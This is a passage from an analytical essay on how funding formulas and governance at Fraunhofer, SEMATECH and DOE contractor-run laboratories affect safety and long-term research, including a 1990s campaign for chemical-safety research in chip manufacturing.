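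A return of four to one is a good argument for advance research. But by this measure, a Fraunhofer project that leads to contracts in year four looks more successful than one that establishes in year twelve that a widely used material is dangerous, because the second finding adds nothing to the return.

### Where the safety research comes from

Fraunhofer's accounts sort income by who paid, not by what the research was for, so they don't show what share of the portfolio is safety research. Some cases suggest how such research comes about.

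In 1971 the federal research ministry started a nuclear safety programme, which led to the first cooperation between several Fraunhofer institutes. In 1982 Fraunhofer gave one of its prizes to four researchers at its institute for toxicology and aerosol research, who had studied whether cadmium particles in the air cause cancer. Companies have the least reason to buy this kind of safety research, and the example shows that an organisation built around contracts can do it and honour it.

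The clearest present-day case is ATHENE, the national research centre for applied cybersecurity, which two Fraunhofer institutes run with three universities in Hesse. Its engineers, lawyers and psychologists study how to protect electricity, transport and other infrastructure. Its 2025 budget was €26 million, of which the federal research ministry paid 70 per cent and Hesse 30 per cent, under a long-term arrangement outside Fraunhofer's regular base funding. The formula therefore does not set this budget, so a bad year for industry contracts should not reduce it. ATHENE is close to the separate safety unit that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports.

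Three more institutes work on the safety and security of artificial intelligence. AISEC, near Munich, looks for weaknesses in devices, software and AI systems and for ways to protect them against attack. IKS, in Munich, develops methods for showing that an AI component, such as one in a car, is safe enough to use. IAIS, near Bonn, published a catalogue in 2021 for assessing AI applications on criteria such as reliability and fairness. State governments have paid for important parts of this work. Bavaria funded the expansion of IKS, and North Rhine-Westphalia funded an AI certification project in which IAIS took part.

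Most of this work is near-term. An assessor can use a catalogue of tests as soon as it appears, and a carmaker wants a safety argument for the model it is about to sell. Some of the underlying methods may take longer to develop, particularly at IKS, but they still have an obvious customer. A study of hazards from AI systems that nobody has yet built would have no such customer, so base funding or a public grant would have to pay for it.

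IAIS also works on model performance alongside safety. It helped lead the development of Teuken-7B, a language model trained on all 24 official languages of the European Union. The federal economics ministry funded the project, whose partners included DFKI, the German AI research centre. The model came out in late 2024, and Deutsche Telekom soon offered it to business customers. A project like this can lead to contracts far sooner than research into new ways of finding out how a model might fail.

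Klingner and Behlau warned that Fraunhofer could earn "quick money" from certification, testing and consulting, but that this would take it away from science and into markets where private companies dominate. The formula does not discourage this, because it counts a euro from a routine test the same as a euro from a difficult research contract. Fraunhofer needs other evidence, such as patents and scientific awards, to tell them apart. An AI testing laboratory could therefore grow quickly and meet its income targets while doing very little safety research.

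### Does the formula shorten horizons?

The argument that it does rests mainly on how Fraunhofer uses the money after the formula has divided it. Base funding reaches Fraunhofer without conditions, but Fraunhofer reports spending most of it on specific transfer projects or on making transfer possible. It usually expects winners of its internal competitions to bring in research contracts afterwards. Its regional transfer centres, called *Leistungszentren*, each get €1 million a year and have to raise at least €2 million a year from industry and €1 million from public projects. In 2024, Fraunhofer spent €150 million on internal programmes, of which €2.5 million went to Discover, its programme for high-risk, blue-sky research.

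Staffing has a similar effect. New researchers start on contracts of three to five years, and in 2012 about a third of all employees were on short-term contracts. This lets a director adjust the size of the institute to the market, but it also makes a ten-year study awkward, because many of the people who start it will leave before it ends.

Fraunhofer replies that base funding is meant to pay for research that companies will not yet buy, on problems that will matter in five to ten years. Klingner and Behlau add that developing a new technology takes at least three to five years of spending before an institute can sell anything. A company recovers that spending through product sales, but Fraunhofer charges clients roughly what their project costs, so it cannot recover what it spent on the early research. They also compared similar organisations in the Netherlands, Finland and Austria and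 concluded that more than half the budget has to come from public sources. On this view, contracts do not crowd out advance research, because without them an institute would have less base funding to spend on it.

This defence is fair but incomplete. An institute in the favoured band that takes a €1 million contract earns €400,000 that no client controls, and the largest internal programme, which had €35 million in 2024, pays for advance research across institutes. Nelson's point about impatient firms also supports the defence.

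Fraunhofer also does much longer-term research when a government asks for it. It does not expect fusion power before 2050, yet it takes part in seven of the 14 projects approved under Fusion 2040, a federal programme worth €370 million over five years. But unlike most long studies of harm, fusion research promises work for German laser and optics firms in the meantime, and industry has shown strong interest in it.

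So the formula probably does not make research more short-term than what companies would do alone, but it keeps most of the discretionary money on work that could attract a paying customer within about ten years. That is long enough to develop a new sensor but too short for many studies of disease. The formula disadvantages safety research more than long-range research in general, because a fusion laser may eventually bring in contracts, while a finding that protects the public may never do so. Where Fraunhofer has done sustained safety research, as in nuclear safety and cybersecurity, a ministry has usually requested it specifically.

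## A board of paying members: SEMATECH

At SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology"), an American research consortium, the companies that paid sat on one board and chose the whole programme together, whereas a Fraunhofer client specifies only the project it pays for. Fourteen makers and users of computer chips, including IBM, Intel and Motorola, formed SEMATECH in 1987-88, after Japanese firms had taken the lead in world chip production. The US Defense Department agreed to pay half of its budget of about $200 million a year. SEMATECH researched how to make chips, but its charter barred it from making any for sale, so members could treat its work as precompetitive research, which rivals are willing to share.

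### Who paid and who voted

Each company paid dues of 1 per cent of its semiconductor revenue. Flamm and Wang report a floor of $1 million and a cap of $15 million, which was 15 per cent of all private contributions. A firm with chip sales of $50 million paid 2 per cent of its sales, while a firm with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5 per cent. Every company had one vote. SEMATECH argued to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the cap and the equal votes kept large members from dominating, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). A company that joined late owed back dues for every year since the founding, so firms gained little by waiting to see whether the consortium succeeded.

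On SEMATECH's original board, the member companies had 14 votes and an association of about 140 equipment and materials suppliers had one. The government had no vote, though the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which supervised the federal grant, had a non-voting seat. By the end of 1991 the federal and Texas governments had contributed about $402 million and the members about $407 million.

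Congress intended this arrangement. The 1987 law, now in the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor Research* (2015), capped government funding at half the cost of SEMATECH's research. SEMATECH had to write a yearly operating plan "in consultation with" the Defense Secretary, but the agreement between them did not count as a federal contract. An ordinary defence contract would have fixed the work and the milestones in advance. Congress also limited the Defense Department's power to modify the programme.

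The law also created an advisory council, with seven of its 12 seats for people from outside government. The Defense Department did not put forward names for those seats, and almost two years later the council had still not met.

DARPA's influence was strongest before it signed the agreement in May 1988. According to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), DARPA first made SEMATECH promise to set clearer goals and to earmark 20 per cent of its budget for projects with outside partners, such as equipment makers, universities and federal laboratories. After that, DARPA reviewed the yearly plans and gave its views at meetings.

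Below the board, an executive technical committee set research priorities, and 14 technical advisory boards reviewed the plans about four times a year. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, says that everyone on these bodies was a company employee, although GAO lists DARPA's programme manager on the executive committee. Member companies also lent SEMATECH engineers, usually for two years, and these engineers held more than half of the technical jobs. Some lobbied for their home companies' pet projects. SEMATECH responded by setting up an investment council of senior managers, whose approval every project needed. Member companies' staff therefore helped propose, review and vote on the research.

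### How the board changed course in 1989

Executives from several members and suppliers wrote the first research plan in 1987. According to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), they planned to spend more than 80 per cent of the budget in-house, mainly on building and running a factory to demonstrate advanced manufacturing methods. Members would then copy what worked. The factory, in Austin, Texas, was meant to go from making circuit lines 0.8 microns wide to 0.5 and then 0.35 microns by the end of 1992 (a micron is a millionth of a metre).

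In February 1989 the executive technical committee agreed to narrow the plan from making a whole advanced memory chip to making only its later layers, and the board approved the change in April. A SEMATECH director told GAO that the consortium lacked the resources for everything it had planned and that some of the tasks would not have benefited members.

Early that year, a SEMATECH study also found that members expected to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their most advanced factories from American suppliers, and most of the rest from Japan. SEMATECH concluded that American suppliers would not survive such a loss of sales without a major effort. Members had their own reasons to want these suppliers to survive. *SEMATECH 1990*, a report to Congress (Mayer 1990), describes their complaints that some Japanese suppliers had delivered advanced equipment to them two years late or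 more. Members also did not want to show new chip designs to suppliers with links to their Japanese rivals.

SEMATECH reorganised in the middle of 1989 and ranked its projects in a new order:

1. projects to avoid a dangerous dependence on foreign suppliers for essential tools;
2. projects to get better equipment or materials sooner, where that would give members a competitive advantage;
3. high-risk projects with high potential returns, which a single firm might not attempt.

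Outside research rose from 20 per cent of the budget in 1988 to 30 per cent in 1989 and a planned 53 per cent in 1990. About half of the 1990 money was for lithography, the step that projects circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer. SEMATECH cut its work on manufacturing methods and dropped the testing, assembly and packaging of finished chips. By 1992 it was using only about 60 per cent of its factory's capacity.

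DARPA had some concern about the move from longer-term research to equipment development, according to CSIS, but the change went through fairly smoothly. The agency could not vote against it but could have refused to approve the operating plan, though there is no sign that it considered doing so. Its programme manager told GAO in 1989 that SEMATECH had consulted DARPA beforehand, and that the new structure had streamlined management. We can't tell whether a DARPA vote would have saved the longer-term work, since the agency may not have felt strongly enough to vote against the change.

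The 1988 earmark did not protect longer-term research. It reserved a fifth of the budget for projects with outside partners, whether short-term or long-term, and supplier contracts counted towards it. Members could therefore plan to spend more than twice the required share on such projects while moving away from longer-term research.

The board of chip makers chose the research that dealt with its most urgent problem, but the research it passed over was also fairly short-term, since the 1987 plan allowed five years to overtake Japan. Mayer noted that SEMATECH's "relatively near-term" objectives let it rely on existing optical lithography, rather than the X-ray and electron-beam methods that manufacturers might need by the end of the 1990s.

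Members got some of what they wanted. Almost 80 per cent of the equipment in Motorola's new factory was American, though the company had first expected to buy most of it abroad, and Intel planned to switch $150 million of purchases from foreign to American suppliers. But GCA, an American maker of lithography machines, closed despite receiving $75 million from SEMATECH.

### Where $990 million went

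GAO's total of $990 million combines SEMATECH's spending from 1988 to 1991 with its budget for 1992. The table lists university centres and national laboratories separately from other outside research.

| Use | Million dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and other facilities | 214 | 22% |
| Factory supplies | 135 | 14% |
| Salaries | 185 | 19% |
| Outside research, mainly with suppliers | 231 | 23% |
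| University centres and national laboratories | 56 | 6% |
| Equipment for particular projects | 84 | 8% |
| Purchased services | 44 | 4% |
| Other | 41 | 4% |

The $55.9 million for university centres and national laboratories is the closest item in the accounts to a budget for long-range research. External work on lithography alone received almost twice as much, $108 million. Most of the $55.9 million went to 11 "Centers of Excellence", groups of universities and laboratories that each studied one subject, such as X-ray lithography at the University of Wisconsin. GAO describes their work as basic research, but SEMATECH also expected them to help develop the technology for its 0.35-micron phase, which by then it planned to finish in 1993. Some of this research therefore had a horizon of only about four years.

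The table also shows little about what SEMATECH's own staff did, because the accounts did not divide salaries and other internal costs among projects. GAO did obtain a breakdown of 1991 technical salaries by field. Manufacturing methods accounted for 30 per cent and lithography for 14 per cent, although lithography received 38 per cent of the outside research money over the five years. So work on methods continued after 1989, but mostly inside SEMATECH.

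The accounts have no heading for safety research. The $12.8 million for "contamination-free manufacturing" was meant to keep particles off the wafers, not to protect workers from chemicals. One of the 14 advisory boards did deal with environmental safety, but it is unclear from the spending figures how much research it led to.

SEMATECH drew up a $1 billion budget for 1993 to 1997, including $561 million for outside research. Its managers listed the projects they wanted, and the chief executive's office made them cut the total to $200 million a year. SEMATECH treated the planned split between fields as proprietary, so GAO left it out of its public report, even though taxpayers were being asked for half of the money.

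### The members who preferred the first plan

In 1992 GAO asked the original members what they were getting for their dues, and all but Micron replied. Six said they were at least breaking even, AT&T and Texas Instruments said they had done so for the first time in 1991, and three gave no overall answer. Harris and LSI Logic said they had not received the returns they expected. Both had wanted SEMATECH's original work on raising yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work) and lowering costs through better manufacturing methods, and were less interested in helping suppliers develop the next generation of equipment.

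Mayer had predicted this division. The largest members already had advanced manufacturing processes and mainly wanted SEMATECH to keep good American suppliers in business, while smaller members hoped to learn those processes. Equal voting gave small companies many more votes per dollar than IBM had, but they still needed a majority to get a programme that suited them.

They could also leave. Members had promised full funding for the first four years and had to give two years' notice before leaving. They could first give notice in December 1989, a few months after the reorganisation. LSI Logic and Micron withdrew in 1992. Flamm and Wang count three departures that year, which left 11 members. When a dissatisfied member leaves, the rest of the board agrees more easily, so the loss of companies like LSI Logic probably made a return to the first plan less likely.

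SEMATECH officials suggested to GAO that the government might keep funding the consortium until one of its largest members decided to withdraw because it was no longer benefiting enough. Under that test, a small member's departure would not be a reason to end funding.

### What changed as federal money ended

SEMATECH's original mission was to give the American chip industry "the domestic capability for world leadership in manufacturing". In February 1990 the board turned this into eight objectives. One was to develop at least one viable American supplier for each key type of equipment, and another was to give members preferential access to everything SEMATECH funded. Serving the nation and giving members a private advantage were therefore both official aims well before federal funding ended.

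SEMATECH adopted a new mission for 1993 to 1997, which was to give American chip companies "the capability to be world-class suppliers". Its equipment objective was now a supplier base "capable of meeting the members' requirements", which no longer had to be American, although the mission still referred to domestic infrastructure. A new long-range plan in 1992 also aimed to shorten the time between generations of technology. These small changes of wording would, on their own, be weak evidence that SEMATECH's purpose had changed.

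The membership changed much more. In 1988 SEMATECH turned away NEC, a Japanese company with a factory in the United States. In 1995 it decided to work with foreign companies on technology for larger wafers, and in 1999 it reorganised as International SEMATECH, which soon had eight American and five foreign members.

The end of federal money in fiscal year 1996 removed one reason to keep foreign companies out, but it was not the only cause of their admission. Members had already formed their own alliances with foreign companies, such as IBM's with Toshiba and Siemens. In 1991 SEMATECH had also given up its members' one-year exclusive right to buy new equipment, because American suppliers needed to sell worldwide to survive. Members could still order and receive the equipment first, but their Japanese competitors could now buy it too. That change benefited suppliers more than members, so SEMATECH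 did not move steadily towards its members' private advantage.

The argument over federal funding also showed how far ahead each side was looking. DARPA proposed to give SEMATECH $80 million in fiscal year 1993 and then to spend the same amount each year on whichever projects best met defence needs, at SEMATECH or elsewhere. SEMATECH officials told GAO that this would shift their research from technologies that companies could use in two or three years to work that companies would not use until ten years after a project ended. The officials had an interest in making DARPA's plan sound impractical, so they may have exaggerated the ten years. Their figure of two or three years is more credible because it described their own programme.

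In 1992, ten of SEMATECH's 12 remaining members indicated they would not raise their dues to make up for a $20 million cut in federal support. Texas Instruments said it would have had to take the money from areas such as new product development. Yet after federal funding ended, the members paid more than they had before. They evidently valued the research more than they had admitted when they were trying to keep the subsidy.

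### Did members do less research of their own?

Economists have tried to measure what membership did to companies' own research. The best-known attempt is a 1996 study by Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, which used data on 71 firms from 1971 to 1993. They modelled each firm's research spending, as a share of its sales, as the sum of:

- a constant for the firm;
- a constant for the year;
- ρ times the firm's share in the previous year;
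- δ if the firm belonged to SEMATECH.

The immediate effect of membership is δ. Because this year's spending also affects next year's, the long-run effect is δ/(1 − ρ).

Irwin and Klenow found that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 or 1.5 per cent of sales, depending on the method, with marginal statistical significance. They reasoned that if companies had joined to fund research that benefits everyone, their spending should have risen by up to 1 per cent of sales, the level of the dues. Because it fell, they concluded that members were sharing work that each would otherwise have done separately. Companies have good reason to do that without a subsidy, so Irwin and Klenow saw no case for public funding on those grounds.

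Flamm and Wang could not reproduce many of the published results, even with the original data. The estimate of 1.0 per cent should have been 0.01 per cent. Twelve of the 71 firms did not make or design chips, and only six had ever belonged to SEMATECH. Flamm and Wang sorted the firms by type, added 46 more and extended the data to 1998.

They limited the original data to companies that made or designed integrated circuits, gave more weight to large firms, and estimated δ at −1.2 per cent of sales and ρ at 0.36. The long-run effect is then −1.2/0.64, or about −1.9 per cent, so a member with $1 billion in sales would eventually have spent about $19 million a year less on research. Companies normally count their SEMATECH dues as research spending, so spending in their own laboratories would have fallen by more, about $29 million a year for this member if it paid the full 1 per cent in dues.

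Unexpectedly, the larger sample made the estimates less precise. Depending on the method and the group of firms, the estimated immediate effect ranged from an increase of about 1 per cent of sales to a fall of more than 6 per cent, and many of the estimates were not statistically significant. Equipment makers that belonged to the suppliers' association generally spent more on research, but this result could also have been chance. Flamm and Wang's finding that members' spending fell is only tentative because the estimates were unstable. They concluded that the model did not fit the data well.

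They also rejected the conclusion about subsidies, because shared research can make a company's own projects more worthwhile. Suppose that two firms each need to spend 60 on preliminary research and 30 on their own product, which will bring in 80. Alone, each would lose 10, so neither would start. If they split the preliminary research, each spends 60 in total and gains 20, so they do research that would not otherwise have happened.

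Flamm and Wang describe two other studies of what members gained. Link, Teece and Finan calculated members' private return on a sample of completed projects, but not the return to society. Horrigan examined share prices and found that SEMATECH's technical announcements helped members that both made and used chips, such as IBM, but did little for specialists such as Intel. Some non-members seemed to gain as well.

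All these studies measure what members spent or earned. A company could have replaced a ten-year project with a two-year one, or cancelled a study of a toxic gas, without changing the figures, as long as its total spending stayed the same. The strongest result is that most members kept paying after the subsidy ended, which is good evidence that the research was valuable to them.

### The case for member control

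In September 1992 GAO concluded that companies, not the government, should lead a consortium meant to make their industry more competitive. Companies know their own manufacturing weaknesses, and since they pay at least half the cost they have a reason to choose projects well. SEMATECH's members had about 80 per cent of American chip-making capacity, so they could agree on standards that no single company could have imposed on suppliers. At least eight members adopted SEMATECH's method for working out the full cost of owning a machine, including the wafers it spoils.

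Member control also let SEMATECH change its plans quickly. CSIS argues that a contract with goals fixed years ahead would very likely have broken up the consortium. It contrasts SEMATECH with European programmes in which officials, often with little experience of the industry, managed a set agenda. DARPA does not seem to have wanted to run SEMATECH that way. SEMATECH's chief administrative officer told GAO in 1989 that DARPA had not pushed for more defence research or tried to manage the details.

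Companies that choose the research also have a reason to send good people to work on it. One member screened seven applicants for every one it sent to SEMATECH for an interview. GAO interviewed 19 engineers who had returned to their companies, and 14 rated their time at SEMATECH as valuable or very valuable. The engineers also brought the research results back to their companies, which outside researchers could not have done as easily.

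GAO's own account weakens part of this case. The company executives who wrote the 1987 plan overlooked how fast their suppliers were losing ground. DARPA doubted the plan before it paid anything, but it objected to vague milestones and too little outside work. So the members' advantage was less in foresight than in their ability to admit a mistake and move the money.

GAO also judged SEMATECH mainly by its effect on the industry's technological position, a test companies can be expected to do well on. Ten smaller chip makers outside the consortium told GAO they had benefited slightly, if at all. Most had stayed out because they could not afford the minimum dues of $1 million, though half of them thought SEMATECH was helping the industry's competitive position at least moderately.

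The senior executives whom GAO praised for their close involvement also pressed for faster and more visible results. From 1990 SEMATECH kept a master list of what each project had to deliver and when. It cut its active projects from about 60 to 37 by 1992 and planned about 20 for 1993. This approach makes sense for a new machine that members need by a certain date, but it raises the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, since a ten-year study of workers' health would have had little to deliver in its first few years.

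## Outside pressure for chemical safety research at SEMATECH

SEMATECH's board had no seat for the people who worked in its members' factories or lived near them. But a coalition of community, labour and environmental groups lobbied Congress, which was paying about half of SEMATECH's budget, and in 1992 won money for research on less harmful ways to make chips.

### Miscarriages among chip workers

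Chip factories clean and etch silicon wafers with acids, solvents and toxic gases. Paterson (1993), in the Texas Observer article *High-Risk High-Tech*, mentions three studies of how this affected workers' health. A 1986 study at a Digital Equipment factory in Massachusetts found a high rate of miscarriages. So did a Johns Hopkins University study of IBM chip workers in New York and Vermont, whose preliminary results came out in 1992. The third study, sponsored by the industry's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), covered 18,000 workers at computer companies across the country and had no results yet.

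Paterson gives no rates and does not say who paid for the first two studies. The number of pregnancies in each study matters because miscarriage is common. Suppose that 15 per cent of known pregnancies normally end in miscarriage and that a solvent raises this to 22.5 per cent. Among 50 exposed pregnancies, there would be about 11 miscarriages instead of the expected 7 or 8, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Among 500, there would be about 112 instead of 75, which would almost never happen by chance. A single factory may have too few pregnancies to settle the question, so the SIA's study was potentially the most useful of the three.

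The main suspects were ethylene-based glycol ethers, a family of solvents. According to NSF's *$10 Million Research Center Aims to Advance Environmentally Benign Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1996), a press release from the National Science Foundation, most chip makers had voluntarily stopped using them by 1996. (The release calls them fluorocarbons, which is a mistake.)

Miscarriages were easier to find than many other harms because they follow exposure within weeks or months. Researchers can look for a higher rate among current and recent factory workers. To find a cancer that takes twenty years to appear, they would have to trace workers who left long ago.

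### The campaign in Congress

Some of the campaigners had followed the industry for almost two decades. The Pacific Studies Center, a research group in Mountain View, California, first learned about the chemicals from the illnesses of women on the production lines, and in the mid-1970s it received a federal grant for a health and safety project. Its director, Lenny Siegel, did not think chip companies opposed preventing pollution, but he said in *Getting Silicon Valley Behind a Green Chip* (The Christian Science Monitor, January 1992) that the industry was "just not structured to do it". SEMATECH seemed to offer the missing structure, since it could develop cleaner methods and spread those developed by others.

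The Campaign for Responsible Technology, an alliance of community, labour and environmental groups, asked Congress to make the environment an explicit goal of SEMATECH and an item in its budget. The timing was good because SEMATECH's funding was up for renewal that year, LSI Logic had announced that it was leaving, and there were rumours that two more members might follow. The campaigners admitted that they had little political influence on the issue, but their support might help SEMATECH if it faced a hard fight over renewal. Rand Wilson, the campaign's coordinator, also argued that a non-toxic chip would make American companies more competitive, which was SEMATECH's official purpose.

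After a meeting in August 1991, the campaign asked SEMATECH which dangerous substances it used and how it planned to eliminate them, but got no answer. In September, after a local organiser criticised SEMATECH in the press, the consortium wrote that it would not continue the dialogue. In November, on the day the campaign published its letters to two congressmen, SEMATECH wrote that it was open to dialogue. By January it had still not supplied a list of substances. These exchanges suggest that publicity in Washington worked better than direct requests, though this account comes from a newspaper story that relies heavily on the campaigners.

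Ron Dellums, a California Democrat who became chairman of the House Armed Services Committee in 1993, took up the request. According to Paterson, Congress authorised $10 million within SEMATECH's budget for research on an environmentally benign chip. This was about a tenth of the yearly federal grant. The campaigners then asked individual companies to match the sum. They also wanted better safety training, jobs for local residents, caps on executive pay and respect for workers' right to organise. Paterson describes the industry's response so far as a mix of reluctant discussion and refusal.

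### Was it a legal requirement?

Paterson writes that the legislation required SEMATECH to consult environmental and labour groups on how to spend the money. SEMATECH (1997) gave a different account in its final report to the Defense Department. It wrote that the House Armed Services Committee had recommended spending levels for environmentally conscious manufacturing in conference committee reports in 1993, 1994 and 1995, and that this language "did not rise to the level of federal statute". It also reported spending more than the recommended amount each year, at times more than twice as much.

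The wording of the law mostly supports SEMATECH. The table of contents of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1993* (1992) has no entry for SEMATECH. The act's part on research authorises about $10.5 billion for the defence agencies together and sets none aside for the consortium. Congress did write binding earmarks into the same part when it wanted them, reserving $200 million for the Strategic Environmental Research and Development Program and ordering that $755 million "shall be used only for" the V-22 Osprey aircraft. The U.S. Code lists a 1993 amendment to the section on SEMATECH's grants, but none from 1992.

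This evidence is not conclusive, because the act's long division on converting defence industries to civilian work could contain a line about SEMATECH without a heading. But the $10 million more likely came from the conference report, in which House and Senate negotiators explain their compromise. The Congressional Record printed the report on this act on 1 October 1992. A conference report does not have the force of a statute, but a body that needs a new appropriation every year has a strong reason to follow it.

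Paterson was therefore probably wrong that the law required consultation, even if Congress did ask for it. SEMATECH had an interest in presenting its spending as voluntary, but it was writing to the department that would have enforced a real requirement and could easily have caught a false statement. The campaigners could not have sued to enforce a recommendation. Environmental and labour organisations did review a draft of at least one document, the industry's long-term safety plan, along with chip makers, suppliers, members of Congress and their staff.

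### What SEMATECH did

That plan was a 15-year "road map" for environment, safety and health, which SEMATECH developed with the SIA. It covered five areas:

- worker protection and ergonomics;
- the design of manufacturing tools;
- using fewer chemicals;
- reducing emissions;
- reducing energy and water use.

A road map lists the research an industry needs but does not fund it. Research Triangle Institute's *Workshop on Pollution Prevention Research Needs for the Semiconductor and Electronic Industries* (1995), a report for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), notes that nobody was yet addressing some of the research in the plan, and that SEMATECH ranked the projects as part of its ordinary funding process. SEMATECH's members therefore still decided which safety research came first. The workshop's participant list includes companies, consultants and officials, but no union or campaign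 group.

In fiscal year 1994, more than $20 million went into 46 SEMATECH projects with environmental, safety or health objectives. That was about 11 per cent of a budget of roughly $180 million, based on the $90 million a year that MRS Bulletin (1994) reports from both the federal government and the member companies. SEMATECH also funded about $11 million of university research in the field, though this may be part of the $20 million. It spent far more on the subject than the EPA, whose own research on electronics came to about $1 million.

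The total probably overstates what the earmark added. Some of the 46 projects, such as sensors that detect moisture before it corrodes equipment, mainly served other purposes and saved water and chemicals as a side benefit. SEMATECH had also begun some of the work before Congress acted. By January 1992 it had demonstrated a way to reprocess acid and had replaced some arsine, a highly poisonous gas, with solid arsenic. SEMATECH exceeded the target twofold, so the target may have been lower than what members would have spent anyway.

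Regulation gave members their own reasons to spend on safety. The Research Triangle Institute mentions the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, as well as German and Dutch rules that would have required electronic equipment to carry a record of its components. Without figures on safety spending before 1993, we can't separate the effect of regulation from that of the campaign. The recommendation did, however, lead SEMATECH to start giving DARPA a yearly account of what it spent on safety and the environment, a heading that its earlier accounts lacked.

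### Savings for the companies

Much of the research could lower costs as well as reduce harm. The table gives examples from SEMATECH's programme and its university projects.

| Research | Harm it could reduce | Effect on members' costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing sulphuric acid | Waste, and accidents while transporting acid | Saves on new acid and on neutralising waste |
| Recycling rinse water | Demand for water and discharge of waste water | Saves on water, if treatment is cheap enough |
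| Using etching gases more fully | Emissions of toxic and global-warming gases | Saves on gas |
| Safer handling of silane, a gas that can ignite in air | Fires and injuries | Fewer accidents, but new controls cost money |
| Burning perfluorinated compounds in exhaust | Emissions of global-warming gases | Adds $45,000 to $100,000 a year |

SEMATECH reported that it was reusing more than 90 per cent of its acid by 1997. The Christian Science Monitor noted that reprocessing also made the acid purer. Since impurities can ruin chips, a factory manager might want this technology even without caring about the environment.

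Unlike the projects in the other rows, the combustion units in the last row were not something a company would buy to save money. SEMATECH's tests found that the units destroyed more than 90 per cent of most perfluorinated compounds, but less than 80 per cent of carbon tetrafluoride. They also needed a lot of fuel and produced nitrogen oxides and corrosive hydrofluoric acid, which needed its own treatment. Members paid for this research too, so they did not limit the programme to projects that would pay for themselves.

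SEMATECH also helped write uniform safety guidelines for chip equipment makers. Without a common standard, a supplier that redesigned a machine to protect workers might lose sales to a cheaper rival. A common standard removes that risk if most buyers ask for it. Members' combined buying power, which had already let them set other standards for suppliers, probably helped here too.

### The missing health studies

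Neither SEMATECH's final report nor the Research Triangle Institute's list of projects includes a study that followed workers' health over time. The closest project developed a method for ranking hazardous materials by risk, so engineers could compare alternatives. Another identified the by-products of manufacturing processes, partly to help factories choose the right protective equipment. Both are useful, but a ranking depends on what toxicologists already know, so if companies switch to a solvent that nobody has studied, it can't show whether the new one causes illness.

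This gap has a reasonable defence. SEMATECH employed engineers, not epidemiologists, and the SIA was already sponsoring a health study. A consortium with a factory and close ties to equipment makers should probably concentrate on changing the equipment. But this left the choice of health studies to the SIA, the industry's trade association. The campaigners had even less influence over the SIA than over SEMATECH, because Congress could at least attach conditions to SEMATECH's grant.

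The campaigners' request also shaped the result, because they asked mainly for a chip made with fewer toxic chemicals, and SEMATECH responded with engineering work toward that goal. As in the earlier example of a board free to choose any safety project, members had no reason to volunteer for a long study that might find their own factories at fault. The campaign would have needed to ask for one specifically, preferably with researchers the companies did not choose.

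### After the federal money

SEMATECH's board voted in July 1994 to continue without federal funding, and the last appropriation, $50 million, came in fiscal year 1996. In April 1996, the National Science Foundation and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, the SIA's research arm, founded a centre for environmentally benign semiconductor manufacturing at the University of Arizona. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and the University of California, Berkeley also took part. The two founders each promised $1 million a year for five years, and SEMATECH added $750,000 to help start the centre.

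The centre gave more secure support to some of the research SEMATECH had funded earlier. Its director, Farhang Shadman, had already been studying water recycling with SEMATECH money, as had Robert Helms's group at Stanford. Stanford News reports that a typical chip factory then used about 20 million gallons of water a month, and that Helms's group wanted to reduce both environmental damage and operating costs. The National Science Foundation describes its engineering centres as places for long-term fundamental research. But companies helped plan the centre's research, which again focused on manufacturing rather than workers' health.

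The centre's budget of $2 million a year was much smaller than that of SEMATECH's programme in 1994, but half of it was public money that did not depend on SEMATECH's board. According to Semiconductor Digest, chip makers, equipment suppliers and universities later contributed as well.

Some of the programme also survived inside SEMATECH. In 1997 its eight strategic objectives still included "environment, safety and health conscious manufacturing", along with meeting each member's target for return on investment. The equipment guidelines and the acid technology could stay in use without a federal subsidy. But Congress's spending targets had ended, and SEMATECH told the Defense Department that it would no longer be subject to GAO audits. It proposed that DARPA keep its non-voting seat. The campaigners lost more, because they had never had a seat and could no longer use the yearly vote on SEMATECH's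 funding.

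## Government-owned laboratories run by contractors

The US government owns the sites of its national laboratories and pays most of the bills, but hires other organizations to run nearly all of them, whereas at SEMATECH it paid half the cost and had no vote. The Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 of these laboratories, which grew out of the wartime project to build the atomic bomb and now also work on particle physics, energy and the clean-up of radioactive waste. Federal employees run one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The other 16 are run by contractors, which are universities, non-profit bodies, industrial firms or partnerships among them.

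The Atomic Energy Act directs DOE to support research on protecting health and promoting safety, and also on nuclear processes and the uses of atomic energy. Safety research is therefore part of the owner's legal duty, though someone still has to decide how much to do.

### Who chooses a project

In principle, the government decides what a laboratory should work on and the operator decides how. CRENEL, a commission that Congress ordered to review the laboratories, described the arrangement this way but found it messier in practice (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015, *Executive Report*).

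Congress votes money for programmes, DOE's programme offices divide it among the laboratories, and a DOE office at each site oversees the work. In fiscal year 2014, the single appropriation for nuclear weapons contained 70 programme lines, which DOE split into 321 budget codes. By the time the money reached individual sites, it was divided into 1,278 separate allocations. In the weapons programme, moving more than $5 million or 10 per cent (whichever was less) between Congress's main categories needed congressional approval, which took three to six months. These restrictions made it hard for scientists to follow up unexpected results.

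The table gives the laboratories' 2025 costs from the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). The first two rows include running costs and equipment as well as research.

| Source of money | Cost, fiscal year 2025 | Who sets the topic | Who decides the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE programmes | $19.7 billion | Congress and DOE's programme offices | The laboratory, within DOE's budget codes and milestones |
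| Other sponsors, such as the Defense Department | $4.0 billion | The sponsor, with DOE's approval | The laboratory |
| Laboratory-directed research | $1.0 billion | The laboratory, if DOE agrees | The laboratory |

Some DOE offices have tried to manage projects less closely. In 2014 the renewable energy office told its managers to double the size of projects, halve their number and set only one milestone a quarter. It still decided every 12 to 18 months whether each project should continue, which is a short interval for a study that may take a decade to produce its first useful result.

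### What an operator gains

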